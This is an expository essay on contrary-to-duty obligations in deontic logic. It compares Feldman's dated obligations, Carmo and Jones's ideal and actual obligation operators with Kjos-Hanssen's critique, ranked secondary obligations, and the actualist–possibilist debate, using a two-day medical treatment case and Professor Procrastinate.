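The doctor ought to give B on Tuesday if she gives B on Monday. This conditional obligation must at some point become unconditional, or the patient will get no benefit from it. It becomes unconditional when the doctor can no longer make the condition false.

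To prove this, suppose that, as of *t*, S ought to see to it that *q*, given *p*, and that S can no longer prevent *p*. Then *p* occurs in every world accessible to S. The definition of conditional obligation covers the accessible worlds where *p* occurs, and the definition of absolute obligation covers all accessible worlds, so here they apply to the same set. Therefore S ought to see to it that *q*. Zimmerman calls this inference "necessity detachment", and Silk calls it "unalterability detachment" in *Why 'Ought' Detaches*.

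If S can still prevent *p*, the proof fails at its second step. Some accessible worlds lack *p*, and one of these may be better than all those that contain *p*, even if S will certainly let *p* happen.

Feldman designed his own medical case, which Arregui reports, to show this. It has the structure of the two-day treatment, except that every course other than A-A and B-B is fatal. It is Sunday, and the doctor will in fact give B on Monday, either on purpose or by mistake. Feldman holds that the doctor ought to give A on both days, that he ought to give B on Tuesday if he gives B on Monday, and that he will give B on Monday. Yet in Feldman's view, the doctor has no unconditional obligation on Sunday to give B on Tuesday.

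Zimmerman gives a case with more stages. Matt can attend a meeting in Los Angeles or one in Chicago, but they are at the same time. To reach Los Angeles he must catch an early plane, and to reach Chicago a later one. He ought to go to Los Angeles, and if he doesn't, he ought to go to Chicago. He could go to Los Angeles but won't. Zimmerman denies that Matt therefore ought, at the start, to go to Chicago.

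His obligation changes when the plane to Los Angeles leaves without him, even if the meeting there has not yet begun. From then on, there is no accessible world in which he attends that meeting, and in the best accessible worlds he attends the one in Chicago. His obligation did not change when he decided not to go to Los Angeles, because he could still have changed his mind. If he then misses the plane to Chicago as well, he is no longer obligated to attend either meeting, though he has violated both obligations.

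Patricia Greenspan had reached a similar rule in a different way in 1975. DeCew illustrates it with a parking ticket. If I get a ticket next month, I ought to pay the fine. But even if I am going to get one, it doesn't follow that I now ought to pay a fine next month, since it may be that I now ought to avoid the ticket, and so the fine. Greenspan concluded that an obligation arises only when the agent can no longer prevent its condition from coming true, and ends when the agent can no longer fulfil the obligation. DeCew accepts the example, but objects that Greenspan still expresses the conditional as O(*p* → *q*). Mark Vorobej, in *Conditional Obligation* (1983), also argues against Greenspan's use of time to decide when an obligation becomes unconditional.

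Many philosophers follow W. D. Ross in thinking that a promise creates a prima facie obligation, which may give way to something more pressing. If this means that you ought to do something given that you promise to do it, necessity detachment makes the obligation absolute once you have promised, because you cannot make it false that you did. You would then have an absolute obligation to keep the promise even if somebody's life depended on your breaking it. Zimmerman reports that Feldman rejected this and other analyses and decided that prima facie obligation was a "mirage". Zimmerman thinks Feldman gave up too soon. On Zimmerman's own analysis, you have a prima facie obligation to keep a promise because keeping it is better than breaking it when everything else is equal, which allows the obligation to give way when other things matter more.

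If Feldman is right, a promise outweighed by a more urgent need does not remain as a weaker obligation alongside the stronger one. The agent may still owe an apology or an explanation, but only because giving one is part of the best course still open. Feldman discussed reparation separately in *Concerning the paradox of moral reparation and other matters* (1989).

### Which inferences remain valid

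The principle that led Feldman away from act utilitarianism holds in his own theory. Suppose that, as of some time, S ought to do A and B. Then some accessible world in which S does both is better than every accessible world in which S does not do both. If S omits A, S does not do both, so every accessible world in which S omits A is worse than that one. So S ought to do A, and by the same reasoning S ought to do B.

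The argument still works if we replace "A and B" with anything that entails A. The general rule is that if S ought to see to *p*, and *p* entails *q*, then S ought to see to *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rule "normative inheritance" and cites Feldman's book for it.

Obligations with the same date also combine. If S ought to do A, some accessible world with A is better than every accessible world without A. If S also ought to do B, some accessible world with B is better than every accessible world without B. The better of these two worlds, or either one if they are equal, must contain both A and B, because if it lacked one of them, it would be worse than the other world. It is also better than every accessible world that lacks A or lacks B, so S ought to do A and B together.

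We cannot combine obligations with different dates in this way. As of Monday, the doctor ought to give A on Monday. As of Tuesday, she ought to give B on Tuesday. There is no time as of which she ought to give A and then B. The theory therefore does not prescribe the worthless mixed treatment that we get when we ignore the dates and combine her two obligations.

Deontic detachment is also valid as long as the date stays the same, for the same reason as in Lewis's logic. On Monday morning, the doctor can use it to infer that she ought to give A tomorrow, and so should make sure there is enough of it.

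Arregui thinks this inference conflicts with how people use "should". Suppose a library rewards punctual borrowers. A borrower should return her book on time, and if she returns it on time, she should receive a reward. Arregui says we would hesitate to conclude outright that she should receive a reward, because that depends on what happens to the book.

Part of the hesitation may come from the library's role. The borrower can return the book, but the reward is up to someone else, and the librarian cannot make her return it. Under Feldman's definition of personal obligation, we cannot derive an absolute obligation for the library from the borrower's obligation and a conditional obligation of the library's. This reply does not help with the doctor, who controls both doses. If she is certain to give B on Monday, it does sound strange to say on Sunday that she should give A on Tuesday. Feldman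 has to accept that claim and explain that it refers to what the doctor does in the best worlds still open on Sunday.

The definition also shares an awkward consequence with Loewer and Belzer's system. Every world accessible on Tuesday contains Monday's dose of B, so the definition, taken literally, implies that as of Tuesday the doctor ought to see to it that she gave B on Monday.

Zimmerman avoids this problem in his own definition. An agent ought to do something only if she can also refrain from doing it, and the obligation may not be dated later than the act. As of Tuesday, then, the doctor has no obligation concerning Monday's dose. This means that inheritance has exceptions. If an agent ought to do A, and A entails something that will happen whatever she does, she has no obligation to bring about the unavoidable part. This seems a minor drawback, since nobody needs guidance about what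 she cannot avoid.

### Duties that apply at the same moment

The gentle murderer's two duties apply to a single act, so giving them different dates cannot separate them.

Feldman's definitions still avoid the contradiction. Suppose that someone can refrain from killing, kill gently or kill brutally, and that these are worth 0, −50 and −100. As long as he can refrain, he ought not to kill. Given that he kills, he ought to kill gently, because −50 is better than −100. But he can still refrain from killing, so he has no unconditional obligation to kill gently. Without that obligation, the inheritance rule does not yield an obligation to kill.

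The contradiction disappears because a conditional obligation stays conditional as long as the agent can avoid the condition, and because Feldman interprets such obligations by comparing the worlds where the condition holds. This solution does not depend on the dates, which fits DeCew's conclusion that times alone are not enough.

However, the murderer's absolute obligations in this theory don't explain why killing brutally is worse than killing gently. He ought not to kill, and by inheritance he ought not to kill gently and ought not to kill brutally. Gentle and brutal murderers each break the general ban and one of the two specific bans, so by this measure they do equally badly. To explain what is worse about the brutal murderer, we have to mention the conditional obligation that he also failed to meet, or compare the values of the worlds directly. The difference is more natural to express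 in Prakken and Sergot's account, where the instruction to kill gently is in force in its own context.

A different problem arises when the murderer can no longer avoid killing his victim but can still affect how she dies. Suppose he has given her a poison with no antidote, and can still give her something for the pain. Since it is now settled that he will kill her, he has an absolute obligation to make her death gentle. By inheritance, he also ought to see to it that he kills her. This is a much more offensive case of the awkward result about unavoidable facts. It doesn't imply that he was permitted to poison her, since as of the moment before he gave the poison, he ought not to have given it. Even so, the claim that he ought to kill her is hard to accept, and Zimmerman's requirement that the agent be able to refrain is a good reason to prefer his version of the definition.

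Some duties that seem to apply at the same moment actually apply at different times. Suppose the rules are that there must be no dog and that, if there is a dog, there must be a warning sign. A dog owner who needs at least a day to find his dog another home will have the dog tonight whatever he does, so he ought to put up a sign tonight and find the dog a home tomorrow. On Feldman's view, he might seem to have no absolute obligation to put up a sign, because he can still find the dog another home, but he can't do that by tonight. Correcting a continuing violation usually takes time, and during that time the violation is as settled as if it were in the past. A murderer who can simply lower his hand needs no such time, so his duties can't be separated in this way.

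According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a strong point in a solution's favour if it handles every kind of contrary-to-duty paradox, though it may be that no single approach does. Feldman returned to the subject in *A simpler solution to the paradoxes of deontic logic* (1990). In *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023), Joaquin mentions that paper as an attempt to solve the problem through possible-worlds semantics. Joaquin also mentions rival proposals that restrict obligations to actions or use other logics, and reports that there is still no consensus. Almeida criticised Feldman's theory of obligation in *The paradoxes of Feldman's neo-utilitarianism* (1992).

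### Errors already made and errors predicted

In Feldman's view, the difference between past and future mistakes follows from accessibility, without a separate principle. By Tuesday, every accessible world includes Monday's dose of B, so the doctor must do the best she can given that dose. On Monday morning, some accessible worlds, including the best one, lack Tuesday's dose of B. Feldman's definition doesn't take into account that she would in fact give Tuesday's dose, so she may not treat it as given.

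Suppose she gives A on Monday, as she ought to, and B on Tuesday, as she was always going to. The patient gains 0. On Feldman's theory, she acted rightly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. If she had given B on both days, she would have acted wrongly on Monday and rightly on Tuesday, and the patient would have gained 7. Either way she does one wrong act, judged by her obligations at the time she acts. Someone who cares mainly about the patient will ask why she ought to start with A when doing so leads to a gain of 0. Feldman can answer that she ought to give A on both days, and that she herself departs from that course by giving B on Tuesday. His further replies are part of his dispute with the actualists.

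On Feldman's theory, whether the doctor ought to begin with A or B depends on what she can still do. If she signs an order on Monday that commits the hospital to giving B on Tuesday, and nobody can cancel it, then A-A is no longer accessible and she ought to begin with B. If she can cancel the order but never will, she ought to begin with A and cancel it. Her obligation differs between the two cases even though it may be equally certain in both that the patient will receive B on Tuesday. The distinction is harder to apply to an addiction or a phobia, because it may be unclear whether the person is unable to do otherwise or merely very unlikely to.

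The effect of the prediction also depends on whose act it concerns, since the doctor must allow for a nurse's mistake but may not allow for her own. Suppose a nurse will give Tuesday's dose, and he will give B whatever the doctor does. The worlds accessible to her are then A-B and B-B, and she ought to give B on Monday. If she will give Tuesday's dose herself, and is just as certain to give B, she ought to give A on Monday.

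This drawback is clearest when the doctor has to prepare in advance. Suppose the hospital has plenty of A but only one dose of B, and a second dose of B will arrive by Tuesday only if the doctor orders it before she starts the treatment. Ordering it costs a little money. In the best world open to her, she gives A twice and orders nothing, so at that point she ought not to order it. Given that she is going to give B on Monday, she ought to order it, but she can still avoid giving B, so this obligation remains conditional. (If the order cost nothing and made no other difference, she would be permitted but not obligated to place it.) She obeys the absolute obligation, orders nothing, and then gives B. The best treatment would now be a second dose of B, but it is too late to order one.

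## Two oughts at once: ideal, actual and secondary obligation

On Feldman's theory, the doctor does nothing wrong by not ordering a second dose of B, even though she is going to need one. This verdict seems incomplete. She ought to have given A on both days, but since she was not going to, it is natural to say that she also ought to have ordered the second dose.

Several writers have tried to let both claims be true. José Carmo and Andrew Jones use two operators, one for ideal obligation and one for actual obligation. Others rank obligations, so that a lower one applies if the agent is not going to fulfil a higher one.

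### Contexts and open worlds

Carmo and Jones published their logic in 1997, expanded it in 2002 and later revised it. It is built around a function called *ob*, which takes a context (a set of possible worlds) and returns whatever is obligatory in that context. Each obligation is also a set of worlds, those in which the agent does what is required, so "Give A on Tuesday" is the set {A-A, B-A}. In the context {B-A, B-B}, where Monday's dose was B, the function should return {B-B}.

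To specify which context matters for the agent, Carmo and Jones give each world two sets of alternatives. One contains the worlds actually open to the agent, and the other contains the worlds potentially open, including some that are no longer actually open. On Tuesday, after a dose of B, only B-A and B-B are actually open to the doctor, but all four courses of treatment are potentially open.

Kjos-Hanssen's *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016), which he wrote in 1996 as a term paper under Jones's supervision, presents the early version of the system. It has two operators for obligations without an "if":

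- O<sub>a</sub>*p*, actual obligation: *p* is obligatory in the context of the actually open worlds, and *p* is false in at least one of them.
- O<sub>i</sub>*p*, ideal obligation: *p* is obligatory in the context of the potentially open worlds, and *p* is false in at least one of them.

The operators' names changed over time. *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010) writes the second as O<sub>p</sub>, for "potential" obligation. Carmo and Jones define a violation of *p* as an unmet ideal obligation (O<sub>i</sub>*p* and not-*p*).

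An agent can be obligated to bring about *p* only if *p* is false in some open world, so no one has an obligation to bring about what is already settled. In every world that is actually open on Tuesday, the doctor gave B on Monday, so she has no actual obligation to have given it. Loewer and Belzer's system and Feldman's definition both have this awkward consequence.

The conditional obligation O(*q*/*p*) holds if *q* is obligatory in every context that contains only *p*-worlds and at least one *q*-world. Factual detachment then requires more than the truth of *p*. An agent actually ought to bring about *q* if O(*q*/*p*) holds, *p* is true in all the actually open worlds, and she can still either bring about *q* or not. The same rule holds for ideal obligation if we replace "actually open" with "potentially open" throughout.

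Deontic detachment combines obligations. If Jones ideally ought to help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if he helps, then he ideally ought to help them and tell them, provided that doing both is potentially open. If he has missed the last train, he also has an actual obligation not to tell them, by factual detachment. He has violated his duty to help, which still holds as an ideal obligation, and he faces no conflict about what to do now. These results meet the three requirements Won set for an account of the firefighter.

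### The doctor after a dose of B

Suppose the doctor gave B on Monday. All four courses are potentially open, and A-A is the best, so she ideally ought to give A on both days. Only B-A and B-B are actually open, and B-B is better, so she actually ought to give B on Tuesday. These obligations don't contradict each other, because D, the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, applies to each operator separately. We also can't combine them into an instruction to give A and then B.

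Carmo and Jones's conditions mean that the result cannot safely be shortened to "ideally she ought to give A on Tuesday, and actually she ought to give B". Under their condition 5(e), whatever is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible. If "give A on Tuesday" were obligatory by itself in the context of all four courses, it would stay obligatory after a dose of B, because the doctor can still give A. She would then have an actual obligation to give A. Using two operators would not prevent this, since both depend on the same function.

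So the ideal obligation has to be a single obligation to give both doses of A, which she can't meet after giving B. Giving A on Monday can't be obligatory by itself either. Suppose the hospital will have no A on Tuesday, so that only A-B and B-B are open on Monday morning. If giving A on Monday had been obligatory by itself, 5(e) would preserve that obligation, and the doctor would have to choose A-B, with a benefit of 0, over B-B, with a benefit of 7.

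Condition 5(e) suits a rule that is worth obeying whatever else happens, such as the ban on fences, but not a step whose value depends on the rest of the plan. To use the condition in the doctor's case, we have to give up the principle that if someone ought to do two things together, she ought to do each of them.

Feldman's dates can also express much of this. "Ideally she ought to give A on both days" corresponds to "as of Monday, she ought to give A on both days", and her actual obligation is the one she has as of Tuesday. Carmo and Jones, however, make both statements about Tuesday, so the violation and the new obligation belong to the same moment.

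Their two sets of worlds also need not correspond to two dates. The inland owner, for example, has a fence and has firmly decided to keep it. The conditions on *ob* do not settle whether his decision rules out the worlds without a fence or whether only physical facts can rule out worlds. If his decision rules them out, he actually ought to paint the fence white, and ideally ought to have no fence. If only physical facts can do so, he actually ought to take the fence down, and the duty to paint it remains conditional.

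Whether firm decisions count matters for future errors. Suppose a doctor has firmly decided on Monday to give B on Tuesday. If her decision counts, she actually ought to begin with B; if it does not, she ought to begin with A, as Feldman holds. The second reading seems better as an account of what she ought to do all things considered, since she can still change her mind.

### A conflict between the axioms

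*First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* appeared in 2018, and this paper described Carmo and Jones's logic as "robust against contrary-to-duty scenarios". In the same year, *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) reported the first theorem prover for it. But Kjos-Hanssen (2017), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, had already shown that three of the conditions on *ob* work badly together. One is 5(e). The others are:

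- 5(b): whether something is obligatory in a context depends only on which worlds in that context it includes.
- 5(d): if something is obligatory in a narrow context, then in a wider context it is obligatory that either it holds or the world lies outside the narrow context.

Each condition is plausible by itself. Condition 5(d), for example, lets us move from "given that she gives A on Monday, she ought to give A on Tuesday" to "she ought to make it the case that, if she gives A on Monday, she gives A on Tuesday". Kjos-Hanssen's argument, applied to the doctor, goes as follows.

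1. In the context of all four courses, A-A is obligatory.
2. Leave out B-A. The doctor can still follow A-A, so by 5(e) it is still obligatory.
3. Put B-A back. By 5(d), it is obligatory that she follow either A-A or B-A.
4. Now consider only the courses that begin with B. She can still follow B-A, so by 5(e) "either A-A or B-A" is still obligatory. By 5(b), this means that B-A is obligatory.

So once she has given B on Monday, she actually ought to give A on Tuesday. If we leave out B-B in the second step instead, the same reasoning shows that she actually ought to give B. She then has opposite obligations under a single operator, which is the problem the two operators were meant to solve. The argument does not use the fact that B-B is worth more than B-A.

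The general argument takes any obligation *p* and any unrelated proposition *q*, meaning that *p* and *q* can be true or false in any combination. It concludes that if *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory given that *p* is violated. Kjos-Hanssen calls this "patently absurd". It would mean, for example, that if the doctor breaks her duty to the patient, she ought to repaint her front door and also ought not to.

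He had made an earlier argument of this kind in his term paper, and Carmo and Jones replied in 2002 by weakening 5(c), a condition about combining obligations. The 2017 argument doesn't use 5(c). Carmo and Jones had noticed that 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) might cause trouble together, but they kept all three in a 2013 version of the logic.

The 1997 system is even more restrictive. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Deontic*, classifies every way of satisfying its full set of conditions with finitely many worlds. One has no obligations. Another has only obligations that nobody can fail to meet. Each of the others has a single forbidden world, and the only real obligation is to avoid it. The doctor could therefore be obliged to avoid A-B, for example, but not to follow A-A, because that would exclude three of the four courses. Kjos-Hanssen checked the classification with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical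 proofs.

### A repair and a further paradox

Kjos-Hanssen traces the conflict to two different ideas of obligation. Suppose each context has a set of ideal worlds. On one idea, anything that holds in all the ideal worlds is obligatory. On the other, the only obligation is to be in one of the ideal worlds. Condition 5(d) fits the first idea and 5(e) fits the second.

If we adopt the first idea, we have to weaken 5(e). Kjos-Hanssen suggests that when we move to a narrower context, the new ideal set should consist of the worlds from the old one that are still available. If none are, the standard can be lowered, but in his words, standards "should only be relaxed when absolutely necessary".

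This gives the doctor the pair of obligations that the original conditions ruled out. Ideally she ought to give A on Tuesday, because she does so in A-A, the only ideal world among the four. Once she has given B, A-A is no longer open and B-B becomes the new ideal, so she actually ought to give B on Tuesday. The ideal obligation does not carry over because the repaired condition preserves ideal worlds, not every obligation from the wider context.

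The repair also bears on a disagreement about what a logic of contrary-to-duty obligations needs. Prakken and Sergot argued that it must rank worlds from better to worse, while Carmo and Jones thought the key was which facts are settled. In Kjos-Hanssen's version, the settled facts fix the context, and a ranking can be derived from the choice of ideal worlds in each context. The doctor's case, at least, seems to need such a ranking, because the settled fact that she gave B doesn't by itself favour B-B over B-A.

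Carmo and Jones published their own revision in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). Kjos-Hanssen found another paradox in the revised conditions. This paradox uses 5(b), 5(e) and a further condition, 5(f). Under 5(f), anything obligatory in each of two contexts is also obligatory in the context that combines them.

His example is a student, James, whose possible grades are A, B, C, D and F. Given that James gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A. Given that he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C. By 5(b), we can say in both contexts that his grade ought to be "A or C". By 5(f), this obligation also holds in the combined context, where only an F is ruled out. Now suppose that an A is out of reach, and his grade will be B, C or D. A grade of "A or C" is still possible, so by 5(e) it is still obligatory. James can meet this obligation only by getting a C,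 so he ought to get a C, even though he could get a B.

In another version, James most wants to marry Alice but can't. He would quite like to marry Beatrice, and he would rather stay single than marry Deirdre. By the same reasoning, he ought to stay single. In both versions, the best outcome is unavailable, and an outcome that is merely better than some others becomes obligatory instead of the second best.

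The paradox arises in the two-day treatment once we change one number. Suppose that B followed by A is worth 1, while A followed by B is still worth 0. Given that the two doses are the same, the doctor ought to follow A-A. Given that they differ, she ought to follow B-A. In both contexts, Tuesday's dose ought to be A. By 5(f), it ought to be A in the context of all four courses, and by 5(e) this is still true after a dose of B on Monday. So she actually ought to give A on Tuesday, for a benefit of 1, even though another dose of B would bring 7.

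One reply is that the doctor could never be in the situation "the two doses are the same". On Monday morning all four courses are open, and on Tuesday two courses with the same first dose are open. If we allow only contexts that arise at a moment of choice, Kjos-Hanssen's arguments about the doctor fail, because each of them uses a context that doesn't. But then the logic can't handle conditions such as "if the two doses are going to differ", and handling arbitrary conditions was part of the reason for having a function from contexts to obligations. James's case is harder to exclude this way, because he might learn on different occasions that various grades are out of reach.

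These problems concern particular conditions on *ob* and do not show that ideal and actual obligations are incompatible. Carmo and Jones's system remains a standard example of a logic designed for contrary-to-duty cases. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) presents it as one of the systems motivated by the failures of standard deontic logic.

### Ranked obligations

Ranking obligations is another way to keep both the best plan and the next best in force. McKinsey's *Levels of obligation* (1979) is an early source for the idea. Holly Smith, then publishing as Goldman, distinguished primary from secondary obligations in *Doing the Best One Can* (1978), and Zimmerman discussed the obligations below the primary one in *Subsidiary obligation* (1986).

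Suppose a man can press only one of three buttons. The first would save ten people, the second would save six, and the third would save one. He could easily press the first, and his primary obligation is to do so. But if he is not going to press it, he has a secondary obligation to press the second, and if he is not going to press that either, he has a third-level obligation to press the third.

We can state this using Feldman's accessible worlds. The best accessible worlds determine the agent's primary obligation. If she is not going to fulfil it, we set aside the worlds in which she does, and the best remaining worlds determine her secondary obligation. If she is not going to fulfil that either, we repeat the procedure.

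On this account, a lower obligation depends on what the agent is going to do, not on what she can no longer avoid, so it can apply while she is still able to fulfil the higher one. The account therefore allows factual detachment with almost no restriction. Opposite obligations do not contradict each other, because they belong to different levels.

The account therefore covers future errors as well as past ones. On Monday morning, the doctor's primary obligation is to follow A-A. She will not follow it, so we set it aside. The best remaining course is B-B, and her secondary obligation is to begin with B. If she needs to order a second dose of B first, she has a secondary obligation to order it.

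Matt, who ought to go to the meeting in Los Angeles but won't, is in a similar position. Zimmerman denied that Matt has, at the start, an unconditional obligation to go to Chicago, but this is consistent with his having a subsidiary one.

Smith's account differs on what an agent is able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she revised it in 1978, so that an agent is able to perform a later act only if the agent would perform it if she now wanted to. The doctor would give B on Tuesday whatever she wanted on Monday, so in this sense she is unable to follow A-A, and beginning with B may already be her primary obligation. A secondary obligation is then needed for a different doctor, who would give A on both days if she wanted to, but doesn't want to.

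### Counting the broken duties

Ranking obligations lets us say how far someone has fallen short. The table compares ranked obligations with the view that the man's only duty is to press the best button.

| Button pressed | People saved | Duties broken if only the best counts | Duties broken on a ranked view |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 |

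Feldman's absolute obligations give the numbers in the third column. Adding the obligations that follow by inheritance, such as the obligation to press at least one button, doesn't help. There are four courses of action, and an obligation is any set of courses that includes the best one. Eight sets do, and each of the three inferior courses is missing from four of them. So a man who presses nothing breaks as many obligations as a man who saves six people.

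Carmo and Jones's definition of a violation has the same limitation. Before the man presses anything, all four courses are both actually and potentially open, so his ideal and actual obligations are the same. Whichever wrong course he takes, he violates the ideal obligation to press the first button.

Feldman's dated obligations solve only part of the problem in the two-day treatment. B-A involves two wrong acts and B-B only one, but A-B also involves only one, even though it does the patient no more good than B-A. On a ranked view, a doctor who follows B-B breaks only the primary obligation she has as of Monday, while a doctor who follows A-B or B-A also breaks her secondary obligation.

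Carmo and Jones's definition does worse here. Once the doctor gives B on Monday, she has violated her ideal obligation to follow A-A, whatever she does next. If she then gives A on Tuesday, she fails to meet her actual obligation, but the definition doesn't count this as a further violation because it covers only ideal obligations. With Kjos-Hanssen's repair, she violates an ideal obligation by giving B on Tuesday, even though that is what she actually ought to do. A separate definition is needed for violations of actual obligations.

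The numbers on a ranked view are less informative than they look, however, because they depend on how finely we divide the options. Suppose A-A is worth slightly less for each minute that the doctor delays Monday's dose. Starting at nine o'clock is best, a minute later is second best, and several hundred later starts are still better than B-B. A doctor who follows B-B therefore breaks several hundred obligations. If we divided the delays by the hour instead, she would break far fewer, even though her conduct would be the same.

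This also makes secondary obligations less useful as advice. If the doctor is not going to begin A-A at nine, her secondary obligation is to begin it at one minute past, and she isn't going to do that either. The instruction to begin with B comes several hundred levels down. We could group the late starts together as one way of following A-A, but we would need a reason, and the obvious one is that she is not going to follow any of them. We would then be choosing the level by asking which of her obligations she would fulfil.

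### Which obligation to act on

An agent with two incompatible obligations needs to know which one to act on. In a review of the collection that included Carmo and Jones's 1997 paper, Jaap Hage separated reasoning about what is ideally the case from reasoning about what someone ought to do in the real world. Hage says, in a passage that Kjos-Hanssen quotes, that the two are hard to reconcile in one logic unless different parts of the logic deal with each, and he credits Carmo and Jones with such a logic.

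On this account, a doctor who has already given a dose of B should act on her actual obligation and give B again. The ideal obligation to follow A-A explains what went wrong, but she can't follow it now. In the repaired logic she could still meet one ideal obligation by giving A on Tuesday, but this would not help the patient. We therefore have to add that the actual obligation has priority in action, which seems right but does not follow from having two operators.

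The ranked views face a harder problem when the doctor must choose on Monday morning. She has a primary obligation to begin with A and a secondary obligation to begin with B. If she should act on the primary obligation, she will give A, then B, and the patient will not benefit. If she should act on the secondary one, it is unclear in what sense the obligation to begin with A is primary.

Defenders of ranked obligations reply that fulfilling the primary obligation removes the others. If the doctor gives A on both days, she breaks no obligation at any level, whereas someone who has promised to be in two places at once will break a promise whatever she does. The doctor has a secondary obligation to begin with B only because she is not going to follow A-A, and whether she follows that plan is up to her.

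This is a good reply to the charge that ranked obligations create moral dilemmas. It also explains why the doctor can't use her secondary obligation as an excuse. If she says she had to begin with B because she was going to give B on Tuesday, we can reply that she could have given A.

Other people can use the secondary obligation more easily. Suppose a pharmacist knows that the doctor will give B on Tuesday whatever anyone says. Feldman holds that an adviser should give whatever advice leads to the best result open to the adviser, even if the advice is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Feldman's example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. On a ranked view, the pharmacist need not say anything false. He can tell the doctor that she ought to give A on both days, and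 that if she won't, she ought to begin with B.

But the defenders' reply works only if the doctor fulfils her whole primary obligation, and she has to act one step at a time. Giving A on Monday fulfils the first half, but it does not remove the reason for beginning with B, which was that she would give B on Tuesday. Similarly, by not ordering a second dose, she does what her primary obligation requires at that point, but she is then less prepared for what she is going to do. A doctor who fulfils her primary obligation up to the step at which she fails may therefore leave her patient worse off than one who never tried to fulfil it.

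## Actualism and securitism: planning around one's own future failings

People often allow for their own weaknesses. Someone who cannot resist reading confidential letters about herself may ask a colleague to keep them, and someone who never finishes long reports may decline to write them. Actualists think a person who plans this way may be doing what she ought to do, while possibilists think she is settling for second best when the best is still open to her. The two sides have argued since the 1970s, mostly about one example.

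### Professor Procrastinate

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that he will soon give as a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, he will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, he will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then doesn't review it, he will get no offer at all. She can review the paper, but if she agreed, she would freely put it off and never do it. Ought she to agree?

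Goldman published the original version of this case in *Doing the Best One Can* (1978), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the standard case in the debate. Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course she can follow. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because the student would then get a second-rate offer, whereas if she agreed he would get none. Both sides accept that she could agree and then write the review. They disagree about whether a course she could follow but wouldn't is relevant to what she ought to do now.

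The doctor who would give B on Tuesday, whatever she does on Monday, is in the same position. Possibilists say she should start with A, which would lead to 0, and actualists say she should start with B, which would lead to 7. Actualists treat Tuesday's dose as fixed because she would in fact give B. Possibilists treat as fixed only what she can no longer change, and on Monday she can still change Tuesday's dose.

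### Goldman's argument for actualism

Goldman had already defended actualism in 1976, using the case of Jones, a university teacher deciding whether to go to the office or stay at home. At the office she could attend a faculty meeting and vote for a language requirement that the college ought to adopt and that will pass only with her vote. She could instead talk to a student who will ask her whether he should seek psychiatric help. At home she could do research for tomorrow's lectures or do the laundry.

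The best course is for Jones to go to the office, attend the meeting and vote for the requirement. But nobody has told her that the requirement is on the agenda. If she went to the office, she would skip the meeting, thinking it routine, and talk to the student. She would wrongly suspect him of inventing his problems to drop her course after the deadline, so she would discourage him from seeking help. He would later have a breakdown. If she stayed at home, he would get help without her, and she would do her research and write up her notes.

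Goldman concludes that Jones ought to stay at home. She sees little point in a principle that directs someone towards a great opportunity when they would use it to do something disastrous.

Goldman reaches the same verdict about people who, unlike Jones, would go wrong through weakness rather than ignorance. Suppose a woman is choosing a birthday present for her sister, who would enjoy a record more than a book. If the woman bought the record, she would like it so much that she would keep it, and have no money left for another present. If she bought the book, she would send it. Goldman thinks she ought to buy the book.

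Goldman points out that we often plan around faults we expect, so treating one's own future acts as fixed is less strange than it may seem. A woman might know that a diaphragm is medically preferable to the Pill, but choose the Pill because she would sometimes not bother with the diaphragm. We might advise a politically radical friend to refuse a post at a university whose social climate would turn him into a conservative elitist. We also plan around other people's faults, for example by not leaving confidential records where students could read them.

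On Feldman's theory, the doctor has to allow for a nurse's future mistake but not for her own. Goldman, however, argues that we have no more direct control over our own future acts than over other people's. I can decide today not to read confidential letters tomorrow, but I may change my mind. My decision may cause me or someone else to act in a certain way later, but it can't guarantee that either of us will.

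This argument seems too strong. People often do something later simply because they decided to do it, but a doctor can't make a nurse do something just by deciding that the nurse will. The comparison is much better when the doctor's resolutions would make no difference to what she does. Goldman's later theory depends on this difference between agents.

### One step at a time

An actualist might say that someone ought to perform whichever act available to her at a given time would lead to the best results. Goldman shows that this simple principle generates conflicting obligations. If Jones got to the meeting, she would vote for the requirement, so attending the meeting would be better than talking to the student. If she stayed at home, research would be better than laundry. The principle therefore implies that she ought to be at the meeting and that she ought to be doing research at home at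 the same time.

To avoid this, Goldman takes the agent's choices in order:

1. Compare the acts that the agent can perform immediately. She ought to perform the one that would be followed by the best course of acts.
2. Compare the acts that would be open to her next if she performed that one. Again, she ought to perform the one that would be followed by the best course.
3. Continue in this way to the end of the course.

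Jones ought to stay at home, do research, and then write up her notes. Attending the meeting is wrong as of now, because she could reach it only by going to the office. As of Monday, the doctor ought to give B on both Monday and Tuesday.

Suppose Jones wrongly goes to the office. Goldman holds that she then ought to attend the meeting, although attending was wrong as of when she was still at home. Actualists of this kind therefore adjust to errors already made, as Feldman does. They agree with him that on Tuesday the doctor ought to give A if she gave A on Monday, and B if she gave B, and disagree only about what she ought to do on Monday.

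Some people object that Goldman treats the same act as both inevitable and optional. When we ask whether Jones ought to stay at home, we take it as given that she would then do research, but when we ask whether she ought to do research, we treat it as something she could decide not to do. Goldman replies that we do this whenever two people are involved. Suppose Green and White are driving towards each other, and White is going to swerve right. We treat the swerve as fixed when we work out Green's obligations, but as optional when we work out White's.

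This shows that one can use both points of view without contradiction. It doesn't show that Jones herself should use both, because White's swerve was never up to Green, whereas the research is up to Jones.

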